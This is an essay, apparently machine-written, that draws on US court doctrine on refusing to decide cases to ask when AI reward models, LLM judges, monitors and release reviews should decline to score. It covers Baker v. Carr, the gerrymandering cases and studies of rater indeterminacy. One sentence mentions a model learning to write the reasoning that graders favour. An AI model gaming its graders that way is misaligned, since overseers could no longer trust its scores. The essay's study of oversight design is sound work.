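# Non-justiciability and AI oversight: which decisions should an AI overseer refuse to score?

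## What does it mean for a court or an AI overseer to refuse a question?

In law, a question is non-justiciable if a court will not rule on its merits, meaning the substance of the dispute. American courts have developed rules for when to decline a question, and the modern rules start from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a case about voting districts in Tennessee. The people and AI models that grade the work of other AI systems have few such rules, although they too meet questions that they perhaps should not answer.

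### Baker v. Carr

Tennessee's constitution required the legislature to divide its seats among the counties every ten years, according to the number of qualified voters in each. The legislature did so from 1871 to 1901 and then stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court recorded that every proposal to redraw the districts failed for more than sixty years, while the number of eligible voters grew from 487,380 to 2,092,891 and their distribution among the counties changed. According to the Tarlton Law Library at the University of Texas, one representative from Memphis came to represent ten times as many voters as a representative from some rural districts. Charles Baker, who chaired the governing body of the county around Memphis, sued Joe Carr, Tennessee's secretary of state. He had little hope of a political remedy, because the legislators who would have to change the map owed their seats to it.

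A three-judge federal court dismissed the case, relying on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Colegrove v. Green* (1946). In *Colegrove*, three Illinois voters had complained that the state's congressional districts ranged in population from 112,116 to 914,053. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that courts "ought not to enter this political thicket". He reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress power over how states elect their representatives, so the remedy lay with Congress and ultimately with the voters. He also worried that a court could only strike down the old map, not draw a new one. That might leave Illinois electing its whole delegation statewide, and the House of Representatives might then refuse to seat the winners.

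Frankfurter's opinion never had a majority. Princeton University's *Baker v. Carr*, a teaching edition of the case, explains in its editors' notes that seven justices took part and split four to three. The fourth vote came from Justice Wiley Rutledge, who thought that the Court had the power to hear such a case under existing precedent but would do better not to use it, given the gravity of the constitutional questions. So only three of the seven justices held that the question lay beyond the courts. Most commentators still read the decision as a general rule, and it worked as one for sixteen years.

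In *Baker* the Court changed course by six votes to two. Justice William Brennan's opinion held that the federal courts had jurisdiction, that the voters were entitled to sue, and that a court could decide their complaint. The voters relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and Brennan wrote that the judicial standards for applying it were "well developed and familiar". Frankfurter dissented, arguing that the case would require judges to choose "among competing theories of political philosophy" and that calling it an equal protection claim did not change that.

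Brennan went back through the older refusals and drew from them six signs of a political question, the kind that US courts leave to the elected branches. In plain words:

1. The text of the Constitution hands the issue to another branch of government.
2. Judges can find no manageable standard for it, that is, no rule that they can locate in the law and apply consistently from case to case.
3. Nobody could decide it without first making a policy choice that is not for judges to make.
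4. A court could not decide it independently without showing disrespect to another branch.
5. The country has an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made.
6. Different branches might embarrass the government by giving different answers.

One sign can be enough, but only if it is inseparable from the case. It has never been clear how much weight each sign carries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine*, a 2014 briefing for members of Congress, reports that four justices later said the six are probably listed from the most important and clearest to the least. It counts only two cases since *Baker* in which a majority of the Court had found a political question. *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), on partisan gerrymandering, became the third.

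### Refusing, losing and waiting

The Illinois voters in *Colegrove* got no relief, just as if they had lost. But a ruling that unequal districts are lawful would have bound later courts and let every legislature know that its map was lawful, whereas the refusal left the question open for a legislature, the voters or a later court. Alexander Bickel, the legal scholar who coined the term "passive virtues" for the ways judges avoid deciding, thought this difference mattered a great deal, because a court that upholds a bad law gives that law some of the court's prestige. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, he warned that a court "can generate consent and may impart permanence", whether or not it intends to.

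Frankfurter himself blurred the line between refusing a question and deciding it. Before he warned courts to stay out of the "political thicket", he wrote that an earlier case had already decided the legal question against the voters. When a judge tells people both that they are wrong and that the matter is not his to decide, nobody can tell whether he has ruled against them or declined to rule.

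A court can also refuse one question and still decide the case. Brennan insisted that the doctrine covers political questions, not political cases, and *Luther v. Borden* (1849) illustrates the difference. In the early 1840s, two rival governments claimed to rule Rhode Island. Militiamen acting for one of them broke into the house of a man who supported the other, and he sued for trespass. Whether they had trespassed depended on which government was lawful. The Supreme Court declined to decide that, accepted the answer Congress and the President had given, and then decided the trespass claim. An AI grader with ten criteria could likewise leave one blank and score the other nine.

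Brennan distinguished non-justiciability from a lack of jurisdiction. A court that lacks jurisdiction doesn't consider the question, because the law gives it no power over that sort of case. When a question may be non-justiciable, the court first examines whether it could identify the duty in dispute, tell whether somebody had breached it, and shape a remedy. Usage has since become looser, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* (2022) treats a finding of non-justiciability as removing jurisdiction. Brennan's version is more useful for AI oversight because it makes refusal a conclusion that the overseer reaches after examining the case.

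Refusing a question is an exception to a judge's ordinary duty to decide, so whoever refuses must give a reason. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) states the traditional rule that a judge may not answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear"), even where the law has a gap.

Three other doctrines keep disputes out of federal court, and the UMKC School of Law's *Constitutional Limitations on the Judicial Power* gives cases for each. To have standing, the person suing must have suffered an actual injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. A case becomes moot once the dispute no longer affects the parties. The Supreme Court found a rejected law school applicant's case moot because a lower court had ordered the school to admit him and he had nearly finished his degree. A case is ripe once the dispute has developed enough for a court to judge it. In 1961 the Court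 dismissed as unripe a challenge to Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, under which the state had only ever brought one prosecution, but it struck the ban down four years later.

### Four reasons

Put together, the courts' reasons for refusing sort roughly into four, and these organise what follows.

Sometimes there is no standard to apply. Brennan's second sign covers this, and so does much of his third, because a judge who must first invent the policy has no law to apply. An AI model told to pick the better of two good poems may be in the same position.

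Sometimes a question is for another body to decide, even if a judge could answer it well. *Baker*'s references to the constitutional text, respect for other branches and political decisions already made all concern who has the authority to decide. Similarly, an AI grader may have excellent survival figures for a risky operation but no authority to say whether a particular patient should accept it.

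Courts use ripeness and mootness to refuse cases that come too early or too late. Under the usual ripeness test, from *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), a court weighs how fit an issue is for decision against the hardship of making people wait. A reviewer who must grade a research plan before anyone has run the experiment faces much the same choice.

The remaining reason to refuse is that judging can itself do harm. This reason fits the doctrine least well. In *Luther* the Court considered the chaos that would follow if it declared a state's government void, and Frankfurter considered an Illinois without districts. But such worries mostly support other grounds for refusal, and on the "classical" view in legal thought they cannot justify refusal at all, because a court with a proper case before it must decide unless the Constitution itself assigns the question elsewhere. The harm is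 also different with AI. Bickel feared that unelected judges would lose legitimacy and that bad policies would gain a court's approval. A court's ruling seldom spoils the evidence in the case it has just decided, but the fear with AI is that scoring changes what is being scored, as when a model learns to write the sort of reasoning that graders like.

Standing has no obvious counterpart. Nobody brings a complaint in a training run. The items simply arrive.

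### What an AI overseer does

An AI overseer is a person, institution or AI model whose verdict trains, ranks, approves or blocks an AI system's work. Overseers enter early. A developer first trains a language model on a mass of text, which teaches it to continue a passage in a likely way. The model then writes answers to prompts, and somebody rates them. In a common arrangement a human rater sees two answers and picks the better one. From many such picks the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to attach a number *r* to any answer, in such a way that

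P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal numbers, each is equally likely to be preferred, and the larger the gap, the more likely the higher-scoring answer is to be preferred. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that earn a higher *r*, which is called the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes it along with a method derived from it, Constitutional AI, in which an AI model rates answers by checking them against a written set of principles.

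An LLM judge is a language model that rates another model's outputs. It usually works from a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Developers can use its scores as reward in training or only to rank systems.

Other overseers make yes-or-no decisions. A monitor, often itself an AI model, reads what an AI agent is doing and allows or blocks its actions. Some monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In a release review, staff or outside evaluators look at the test results for a whole system and approve the release or hold it back.

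A verdict is a score if it has an effect, whether it is a number, a preference or a pass. A refusal to score is a decision to give no score, which is different from an AI model declining a user's request. Some scores can look like refusals, such as a tie, which pulls the reward model's scores for the two answers, r(A) and r(B), closer together. Five out of ten and zero are also scores, so a grader that gives zero to every answer it cannot follow is ruling against those answers, whatever it writes in the comments. After a true refusal, the comparison contributes nothing to the reward model, though its absence may still affect what the trained system learns.

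Some AI graders can already decline to score. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges could return "cannot assess" on yes-or-no criteria and "not applicable" on graded ones. Most of their abstentions fell on one set of rated chatbot conversations, and nearly all of those concerned a single criterion, error recovery. A decision model in the same study, Jev Choice, had abstained on most of the same items. Probably the chatbot had made no error in those conversations, so there was no recovery to grade. Similarly, when President Washington asked the Supreme Court in 1793 for legal guidance on neutrality between France and England, Chief Justice John Jay replied that the Court could interpret the law only in a real case.

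In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), both physicians and LLM raters could mark an answer "Abstain". The abstention rate is the share of a grader's ratings that are abstentions. Coverage is one minus that rate, or the share of cases the grader scores. Coverage alone doesn't show whether a grader abstains on the right cases, because a grader with 95 per cent coverage could be refusing the right twentieth of its cases or a random twentieth. Each LLM rater graded 19,000 answers, which the study sorted into four tiers by how hard physicians had found the questions. The tiers make it possible to check whether a model abstains on the questions that physicians found hard.

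A monitor needs a default for when it gives no verdict. A court that dismisses a case leaves in place a state of affairs that everyone already knows. An agent's next command either runs or waits, so a monitor that gives no verdict has in practice allowed the action or held it, depending on how an engineer set up the system.

An overseer that refuses to score an output can still read it, keep a record of it, and escalate the case, which means passing it to a stronger or more legitimate decision-maker. For example, a developer might keep a model's chain of thought out of the reward and still have a monitor read every line for signs of trouble. An overseer that also stops watching loses this information, and then nobody can tell later whether refusing to score was a good idea.

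### The nearest existing work

Two searches of a large preprint archive found no work that applies non-justiciability to AI oversight. The searches did not cover law journals or the wider web, so such work may well exist. The most closely related work is by Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar who works on AI.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, starts from administrative law, which governs expert government agencies. Congress creates agencies that know more than it does and that may drift from the purpose it gave them. The law therefore limits what Congress can delegate. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it must be extremely explicit on questions of major significance. The law also imposes procedural requirements, so a court that cannot tell whether an agency reached the right answer can still check that it considered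 the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo applies these ideas to AI. An AI system might research and propose the threshold at which a company must run full safety evaluations, with an accountable human to accept or reject the proposal. Society might reserve other matters, such as critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI, for humans or for AI under close human direction.

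He calls his analysis preliminary, and it concerns which decisions to give to an AI in the first place, but it bears on refusal in two ways. First, if nobody should delegate a decision to an AI, then an AI overseer should send that decision back if it receives it by accident. Second, reviewing procedure is an alternative to refusal, since an overseer that cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge how the system arrived at it.

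Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, takes the second idea further by proposing "deference to audit", under which a court would ask whether an agency had tested its AI tools against set standards, instead of trusting the agency's expertise. As an example of that trust, he quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during deliberations over a technical case on air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." This is deference, in which a court gives weight to another body's judgment but still decides the case, as Stevens's court did.

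In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo argues that AI models are closely analogous to judges. Judges extend patterns from precedent, and models extend patterns from training data, to situations that nobody foresaw. Both need guidance when the patterns support several answers. Caputo pairs Ronald Dworkin's theory, in which judges settle hard cases by appeal to moral principle, with Constitutional AI. He pairs Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning by analogy with alignment methods that consult a store of earlier cases. But the judge he describes at the start always reaches a decision. If several rules fit the precedents equally well, she chooses the best of them on grounds of justice, policy or principle. Non-justiciability concerns the cases she should decline to decide.

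*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the discretion of judges with the latitude that raters have when they decide, for instance, whether a chatbot should suggest a medicine or send the user to a doctor. It warns that developers who don't examine this latitude cannot know what they are aligning their models to. Discretion is freedom in how to decide, so it leaves open whether to decide at all. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field and finds three ways of using law in alignment: as rules for AI systems to obey, as a source of methods for interpreting rules, and as a source of structural ideas for building trustworthy systems. Justiciability would belong with the structural ideas.

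### Where the comparison is weak

Courts refuse many questions to protect elected bodies, and these refusals are not evidence that judges couldn't answer. Brennan described the political question as "primarily a function of the separation of powers", meaning the federal courts' relations with Congress and the President, so the doctrine did not protect Tennessee, which is a state. In *Luther*, Chief Justice Roger Taney accepted that Congress could have given judges the job of identifying Rhode Island's lawful government, but Congress had not done so, which was reason enough to refuse. An engineer who searched the case law for signs that a question is too hard to grade would find many cases that courts refused for other reasons. An AI grader has no coequal branch to respect. If it refuses because a decision belongs to someone else, its designers have to specify who that is, without a constitution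 that settles it.

Courts and AI overseers also leave the decision to different people when they refuse a question. A federal court's refusal usually leaves it to people whom voters can remove, although Tennessee shows that this check can fail. If an AI overseer refuses, the decision goes by default to whoever runs the system, often the company that wants to train or release the model. Kolt and colleagues point out that the private corporations now shaping AI differ greatly from the public institutions that make law. A refusal that looks modest from a judge may simply let the company proceed when it comes from the company's own grader.

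Part of the case for letting courts refuse questions is that courts are few and slow, and their mistakes last. This applies less to AI overseers, which are cheap enough that a developer can run an LLM judge ten times on the same answer to check that its verdicts are consistent, and can retrain or replace it when it does badly. But while a court that decides one case wrongly sets one bad precedent, which lawyers will attack in the open, a grader with a slight bias repeats it in every comparison. Training then pushes the model towards whatever the grader overrates, and replacing the grader afterwards does not remove what the model has already learned.

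Judges also explain their refusals. Brennan could draw six signs from more than a century of refusals because earlier judges had written down why they refused and their colleagues had written down why they disagreed. A grader's "cannot assess" leaves only a blank cell in a table. Unless the designers also ask the grader for a reason, nobody will be able to find similar signs in its refusals.

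## Is there a standard to judge by?

Among the courts' reasons for refusing a question, the lack of a standard applies most easily to AI graders, which often have to use undefined words such as "helpful" or "fair". The leading American example concerns gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour the party that draws them. A mapmaker "packs" some of the other party's voters into a few districts, which that party wins by far more votes than it needs, and "cracks" the rest across many districts, where they are too few to win. The U.S. Supreme Court spent decades looking for a rule to separate lawful maps from unlawful ones before giving up in 2019.

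### From Vieth to Rucho

In *Davis v. Bandemer* (1986), a case about Indiana's state legislature, a majority of the justices agreed that courts could hear complaints about gerrymandering, but no majority agreed on how to decide them. Four justices wanted proof that the mapmakers had meant to discriminate and had succeeded. Two would have asked whether the mapmakers had distorted the boundaries deliberately and arbitrarily. The other three found no manageable standard.

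The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question in *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), a challenge to Pennsylvania's congressional map. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for four justices, would have barred courts from hearing partisan gerrymandering claims. He wanted a standard that would show legislatures the limits of their discretion, constrain judges and win public acceptance, and he thought "fairness" was too soft to do any of this. The four dissenters proposed three different standards. That left Justice Anthony Kennedy with the deciding vote. He found no generally accepted definition of fair districting and no rules to confine the judges who applied one. He therefore voted against the Pennsylvania voters who had challenged the map, but he added that "in another case a standard might emerge". Dorf (2004), a law professor writing two weeks after the decision, suggested that it might prove to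 be a warning about gerrymandering rather than the permission it appeared to be.

Scalia and Kennedy both found no standard to judge by, but Scalia wanted to refuse such cases permanently, while Kennedy wanted to refuse them only until somebody found a workable rule. An AI overseer has the same choice. If it refuses permanently, nobody has a reason to keep looking for a standard.

Kennedy had retired by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), which concerned two congressional maps. In North Carolina, Republican legislators had told their mapmaker to preserve their party's 10–3 majority in the state's congressional delegation, and in 2016 Republican candidates won ten of the thirteen seats with 53 per cent of the vote. One of the legislators said he thought "electing Republicans is better than electing Democrats". In Maryland, Democrats wanted seven of the eight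 seats. They needed to move about 10,000 people out of one Republican district to equalise populations, but they moved about 360,000 out and 350,000 in, and won the seat. Federal trial courts struck down both maps, and the Supreme Court threw out both rulings by five votes to four.

Chief Justice John Roberts started from the premise that a legislature may lawfully seek some partisan advantage, so a court would have to decide how much is too much. To do that, it would need a fair map for comparison, but he argued that the usual ideas of fairness conflict. If a state makes as many districts as possible competitive, a party with a narrow statewide lead may win nearly all the seats. If it aims for seats in proportion to votes, it has to concentrate some groups of voters and split up others to create safe seats for each side, and so gives up competitive districts. It could instead follow traditional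 criteria, such as keeping districts compact and towns whole, but where one party's voters live mostly in cities, even a map drawn without partisan intent concentrates them in a few districts. Roberts found nothing in the Constitution that chooses among these ideas. Even if it did, a court would still have to decide how far a map could depart from the fair result. He asked whether a legislature could draw a map that gave six seats to two if five to three best matched the statewide vote.

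He said the districting cases that federal courts do hear are different. Equal population is largely arithmetic. Racial gerrymandering sorts people by race, which is suspect in any amount, so a court can ask the state to stop entirely. He also objected that the North Carolina court's test required judges to predict whether a party's advantage would last. In *Vieth*, Pennsylvania's Democrats had complained of a map that shut them out. Two years after they lost the case, they went from seven of the state's nineteen seats to eleven.

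### The simulated maps

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting for four justices, replied that lower courts had already done what the majority called impossible. Fortune (2019) reported that federal courts in five states had found ways to identify excessive gerrymanders. According to Kagan, they had largely converged on one test, which required voters to prove that the mapmakers' main purpose was to entrench their own party and that the lines substantially diluted the other side's votes. If they did, the state had to offer a legitimate, non-partisan reason for its map.

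To show the map's effect on votes, the North Carolina voters relied on computer simulations. An expert had a computer randomly draw thousands of complete maps that respected the state's geography and the legislature's declared criteria, except for partisan advantage. He then used precinct-level votes from past elections to work out how many seats each party would have won on each map. He ranked the maps from the most Republican result to the most Democratic and looked at where the real map fell.

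The first expert produced 3,000 maps. Every one would have given the Democrats at least one more seat than the state's map, and 77 per cent would have given them three or four more. A second expert ran 24,518 simulations using more generic criteria. Over 99 per cent would have given the Democrats at least one more seat, and over 70 per cent would have given them two or three more.

The simulations largely provide the starting point that Roberts said was missing. The courts compared North Carolina's map with the maps the state could have drawn under its own rules, so the judges did not have to choose a theory of fairness. Roberts objected that the gerrymanderers write those rules. A legislature that knew the test could choose criteria that shifted the whole set of simulated maps in its favour. AI evaluation has the same weakness when a developer writes the rubric for its own model.

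Kagan's dissent gave a deliberately blunt answer to the question of how much is too much: "This much is too much." Roberts replied that she had not even tried to state a rule, since a judge would have no way to decide whether to draw the line 25 or 75 per cent of the way from the middle map. But a judge can see that a map more extreme than all 3,000 alternatives is over the line without knowing exactly where the line is. If the state's map had come from the same random process as the alternatives, it would have had at most a one in 3,001 chance of being the most extreme. Its position is therefore evidence that somebody probably manipulated the map, and the three or four lost seats show that the manipulation mattered. A court would want both kinds of evidence, because in a state where nearly all maps give the same result, the most extreme might differ by a single seat.

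*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two problems that fit Roberts's two objections. A rating task is ambiguous if it doesn't give enough information to settle on one interpretation ("which kind of fairness?"), and vague if it doesn't show where to draw the line ("how much is too much?"). These problems call for different responses. If a grader has to judge whether an answer is "concise" and the rubric doesn't specify a maximum length, it can still fail a 2,000-word reply to a yes-or-no question, and should hesitate only near the line. If it has to pick the "better" answer and the rubric doesn't specify whether kindness or candour counts for more, the doubt can affect any comparison in which the two conflict, however large the difference between the answers.

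### Is manageability a test at all?

Several legal scholars doubt that manageability is an independent test. Fallon, in *Political Questions and the Ultra Vires Conundrum* (2020), points out that *Rucho* was unusual because it rested on the lack of a standard alone. In the two earlier cases that the Court had dismissed as political since *Baker*, the Constitution gave the matter to another branch. One concerned the training of the National Guard. The other concerned the Senate's procedure for trying impeachments, and there the lack of standards only strengthened the conclusion that the matter belonged to another branch.

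Fallon argues that the considerations behind a refusal are often inseparable from those behind a ruling on the merits. He thinks this is why the Court so rarely needs the doctrine. G. Michael Parsons and Michael Gentithes, two other legal scholars, also dispute that manageability can stand on its own. Other possible rulings in *Rucho* illustrate the criticism. The Court could have held that the Constitution allows every partisan map, which would have been a manageable rule. It could also have held that the Constitution forbids only maps at the far end of the simulated range, which was close to what lower courts were already doing. The majority rejected the second rule because it found no basis for it in the Constitution, which is a view about what the Constitution requires. A finding that no manageable standard exists may therefore mean that the judges could not find one, or that they did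 not want to adopt the ones proposed.

The best defence of manageability rests on its effects over many cases. Suppose a judge decided each map by feel. She might be right most of the time, but no legislature could tell in advance what it was allowed to do, the losing party would suspect her of voting for her own side, and the next judge might decide the other way. Kennedy feared that courts acting without clear limits would take on political responsibility for districting. On this view, a standard is valuable because it lets other people predict a judge's decisions and notice when she departs from it. Fallon adds that the doctrine lets the Court tell everyone, as firmly as it can, not to expect a solution from judges.

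This defence works better for AI graders than for courts, because a developer can measure how consistent a grader is. It can give two graders the same thousand answers, or reword a rubric without changing its meaning, and count how many verdicts change, whereas a court cannot rehear a thousand cases. But the legal test requires a standard that judges can find in the law as well as apply consistently. A rule that the longer answer always wins would make a grader perfectly consistent, but it would be useless because nothing in the purpose of the evaluation supports it. High agreement between graders can therefore come from a shared bias as well as from a good standard.

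### Standards that come from judging

Judges sometimes find a standard by deciding cases, so waiting for one before judging anything can be a mistake. When the Supreme Court agreed in 1962 to hear the Tennessee voters' complaint, it sent the case back without saying how equal the districts had to be. The phrase "one person, one vote" appeared the next year, in a case about primary elections in Georgia. In 1964 the Court applied the idea to congressional districts, and a few months later, in *Reynolds v. Sims*, it required both houses of a state legislature to have districts of roughly equal population. It reasoned that diluting the weight of a citizen's vote can deny the right to vote as effectively as keeping the citizen from the polls.

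The equal-population rule was not obvious in 1962, although it looks so in hindsight, and Roberts used its simplicity in 2019 to explain why equal population belongs in court and gerrymandering does not. Frankfurter had warned, correctly, that judges would have to choose between theories of representation. Many states had deliberately given weight to counties as well as to people, as the United States Senate gives weight to states, and the Court decided that representation should be based on population. The rule also did not settle how much inequality is too much. *Reynolds* did not demand mathematical exactness, and in *Brown v. Thomson* (1983) the Court treated a spread of less than 10 per cent between the largest and smallest state legislative districts as generally minor. The Constitution does not mention that figure, just as it does not mention a distance from the middle map.

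*Bandemer* shows that deciding cases does not always produce a standard. The Court allowed gerrymandering claims in 1986, but thirty-three years later it still had no test that five justices accepted. Lower courts eventually converged on a standard, with the help of computing power that nobody had in 1986. As Kagan noted, Kennedy had predicted in *Vieth* that the technology helping mapmakers would also help judges. The record supports trying to develop a standard through cases, but doing so can take a generation, during which the parties face unpredictable rulings.

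AI overseers can avoid most of that drawback. A federal court may rule only in a real dispute, and its ruling binds the parties. A developer can ask graders to rate a few hundred old answers, compare their reasons, write a rule, and then discard the ratings without using them to train or block anything. These practice ratings are not scores, since they have no effect on the system. An overseer can therefore work out a standard, as the courts worked out "one person, one vote," while still refusing to score.

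### Problems in which every choice changes the others

Some questions are hard to judge for a different reason. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller called a problem "polycentric" if each part of the answer changes what the other parts should be. In his best-known example, a Mrs Timken's will left a mixed collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which painting. Giving one museum the Renoir may change whether it should also get the Cézanne, so a judge cannot hear arguments on each painting separately. Fuller compared such a problem to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all of them. He thought that courts handle these problems badly because the parties can argue only about the part in front of them.

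Jeff King, a public lawyer at University College London, replied that nearly every dispute is partly polycentric. A ruling on a tax exemption, for example, changes how other taxpayers arrange their affairs, what the government collects, and which neighbouring exemptions still make sense, yet courts decide tax cases every day. If polycentricity alone justified refusal, courts would have to refuse most of their work. Fuller had conceded that almost all cases contain some polycentricity and that the difficulty is knowing when there is too much, which brings back the problem of vagueness.

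After King's reply, polycentricity can't serve as a general reason to refuse, but Fuller's point still helps in deciding what to score. District lines are polycentric because moving one changes the neighboring district too. The North Carolina experts simulated complete maps and compared whole outcomes, so nobody had to judge whether any single line was fair. An overseer can often do the same. Suppose an AI agent has restructured a large program, and a grader is asked to rate each changed file separately. One file may look needlessly complicated because the agent moved work into it to simplify ten others. The grader should decline to rate that file alone and instead rate the whole program, for instance by whether it still works and how easy it is to change.

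### When raters disagree

In AI evaluation, disagreement among raters is the usual sign that a standard is missing, and the usual response is to take a majority vote. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the choice of an LLM judge. Developers commonly ask several people to rate each output, treat the most common answer as correct (the "gold label"), and prefer the judge that matches the gold labels most often. This method assumes that each item has one correct answer. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate if more than one answer is reasonable.

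Most developers use forced choice, in which a rater must pick exactly one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, in which the rater marks every option that she thinks reasonable. Asked whether a comment is toxic, a rater who would accept either answer has to pick "yes" or "no" under forced choice, but can mark both in a response set. Guerdan and colleagues describe the loss of information with a short formula:

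O = F · E · θ*

Here θ* gives the share of raters who would settle on each response set if they worked carefully. The matrix E describes their errors, such as lapses of attention. The matrix F describes which single option raters pick when they would accept several. O is the share of raters who choose each option, and with forced choice the developer sees only O. Many combinations of θ*, E and F lead to the same O. The researchers prove that even if nobody makes errors, the developer can recover θ* from forced choices only if the list of options has an entry for every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding a "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

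People and AI models may also choose differently when they would accept either answer. If human raters tend to choose "not toxic" and an LLM judge tends to choose "toxic", they will seem to disagree about comments they view in exactly the same way. A judge that understands the comments less well but shares the raters' tendency can then rank higher.

The researchers tested this on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with human toxicity ratings. They treated each comment as if an AI system had written it and compared five commercial judges: Mistral Small, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini. The original raters had to pick one option, and the data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knew how likely raters in that combined group were to have also accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several values for this probability, which they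 called β. For each value, they measured how often a judge would agree with the human raters on whether to allow or block a comment. The usual method, counting matches with the gold label, picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet every time.

| Assumed β | Agreement of the judge the usual method picked | Best judge available | Its agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 |
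| 0.3 | 0.55 | Mistral Small | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | Mistral Small | 1.00 |

At a β of 0.3 the chosen judge did about a third worse than the best one, in line with the researchers' main result of 34 per cent. The later conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), extended the work to eleven rating tasks and nine commercial models, and there the usual method picked judges up to 31 per cent worse.

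The Civil Comments result depends heavily on β, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. Mistral Small's agreement with the raters was 0.06 at a β of 0 and 1.00 at a β of 0.4, so whether it was a terrible judge or a perfect one depends on what the raters would have marked if asked. Better statistics could not fix this afterwards. At a β of 0, one of the measures designed for response sets selected Mistral Small over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far worse choice than the usual method made. The models tested are now old, but a newer judge would not solve the problem, because it comes from how developers collect the human ratings.

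In simulations, the same researchers found that an inexpensive change to the form, adding an option for every response set, made one rating per item as good for selecting judges as three ratings per item were without it. They also found that rater errors usually harmed the choice of judge less than forced choice did. Every judge is compared with the same faulty ratings, so the order of the judges often stays the same. The errors did more harm to estimates of how common toxic outputs were.

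### Three ways to get a 50–50 split

Imagine that ten raters compare two answers, A and B, to each of three requests. One user wants a name for a bakery, and both suggestions are good. Another asks for 17 times 23. Answer A correctly gives 391. Answer B gives 381, and five raters think it is right because they make the same arithmetic mistake. A third user wants help with a letter of condolence. Answer A is candid about the dead man's faults, Answer B leaves them out, and the raters firmly disagree about which letter a grieving family should receive.

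| Request | Pick one | Mark every acceptable answer | After a careful second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery name | 5 for A, 5 for B | 10 mark both | 10 mark both |
| 17 × 23 | 5 for A, 5 for B | 5 mark only A, 5 mark only B | 10 mark only A |
| Condolence letter | 5 for A, 5 for B | 5 mark only A, 5 mark only B | 5 mark only A, 5 mark only B |

Under forced choice, a developer sees the same split in all three cases. For the bakery, θ* puts all ten raters on "both" and F divides them evenly. For the multiplication, θ* puts all ten on "only A" and E moves half of them to B. Asking for response sets separates the bakery from the other two, but the developer still needs the second look, with a calculator or clearer instructions, to distinguish a mistake from a disagreement of principle.

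A reward model trained on these 5–5 splits would correctly learn to give the two bakery names about the same reward, but it would also learn that 381 is as good as 391. An overseer that refused to score any even split would lose little on the bakery question, but it would lose useful training data on the arithmetic one. Adding an eleventh rater would make things worse for the bakery question, because a 6–5 vote would make one good name the gold label, and a judge that preferred the other would be marked wrong.

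An LLM judge has to check its work against something outside itself, such as a calculation, a source document or a person who knows the subject. Running the judge again can't replace this check. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how inconsistent LLM judges are with themselves across a range of text-generation tasks. If a judge splits 5–5 over ten runs, the question may have two good answers, or the judge may be unreliable.

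### Telling the situations apart

Together, the gerrymandering cases and the rating experiments suggest a procedure for an overseer that suspects it has no standard.

1. Ask raters to mark every answer they would accept, and let them say that they cannot tell. If most of them mark several answers, several answers are acceptable.
2. If they mark different single answers, have them look again with better tools and instructions. If they now agree, there was a standard all along and some of them had misapplied it.
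3. If they still disagree, have somebody write a rule based on practice ratings, and state what purpose of the evaluation supports it. Then give the rule to new raters and new cases. If they apply it consistently, and the stated purpose does support it, the standard existed but nobody had written it down.
4. If repeated attempts fail, or if two rules work equally well, give opposite verdicts and have equal support, treat the question as having no standard for now.

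The procedure also has a vague threshold, because somebody must decide how much agreement is enough at each step and no level is uniquely right. The overseer can at least fix the level before it sees the results, so that it can't choose one to suit the verdict it wants. It should also allow for chance, since two raters who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins will agree half the time.

If several answers are acceptable, the overseer should refuse to rank them against each other but still score everything else. For example, it can pass two suggested names for a bakery and fail a third that is obscene. If it left the whole item unscored, the obscene name would wrongly avoid a failing score.

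An overseer can justifiably refuse to score a decision temporarily if the standard for it hasn't been written yet. It should keep its verdicts out of training while somebody writes the rule. Kennedy did roughly this in *Vieth*. The condolence letters may be such a case. A developer might review fifty of them and find that the raters agree once they know whether the family asked for honesty. The disagreement would then have come from missing information in the request, and adding a sentence to the rubric would fix it.

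Only the fourth outcome supports a refusal with no end date, and even then only for the cases in doubt. If the standard is vague, the overseer can still score the extreme cases, as Kagan wanted the Court to do. If the standard is ambiguous, the overseer should refuse only the comparisons whose result depends on which meaning is used, and score the rest. For example, it can mark down a condolence letter for getting the dead man's name wrong, because that makes the letter worse under any of the meanings.

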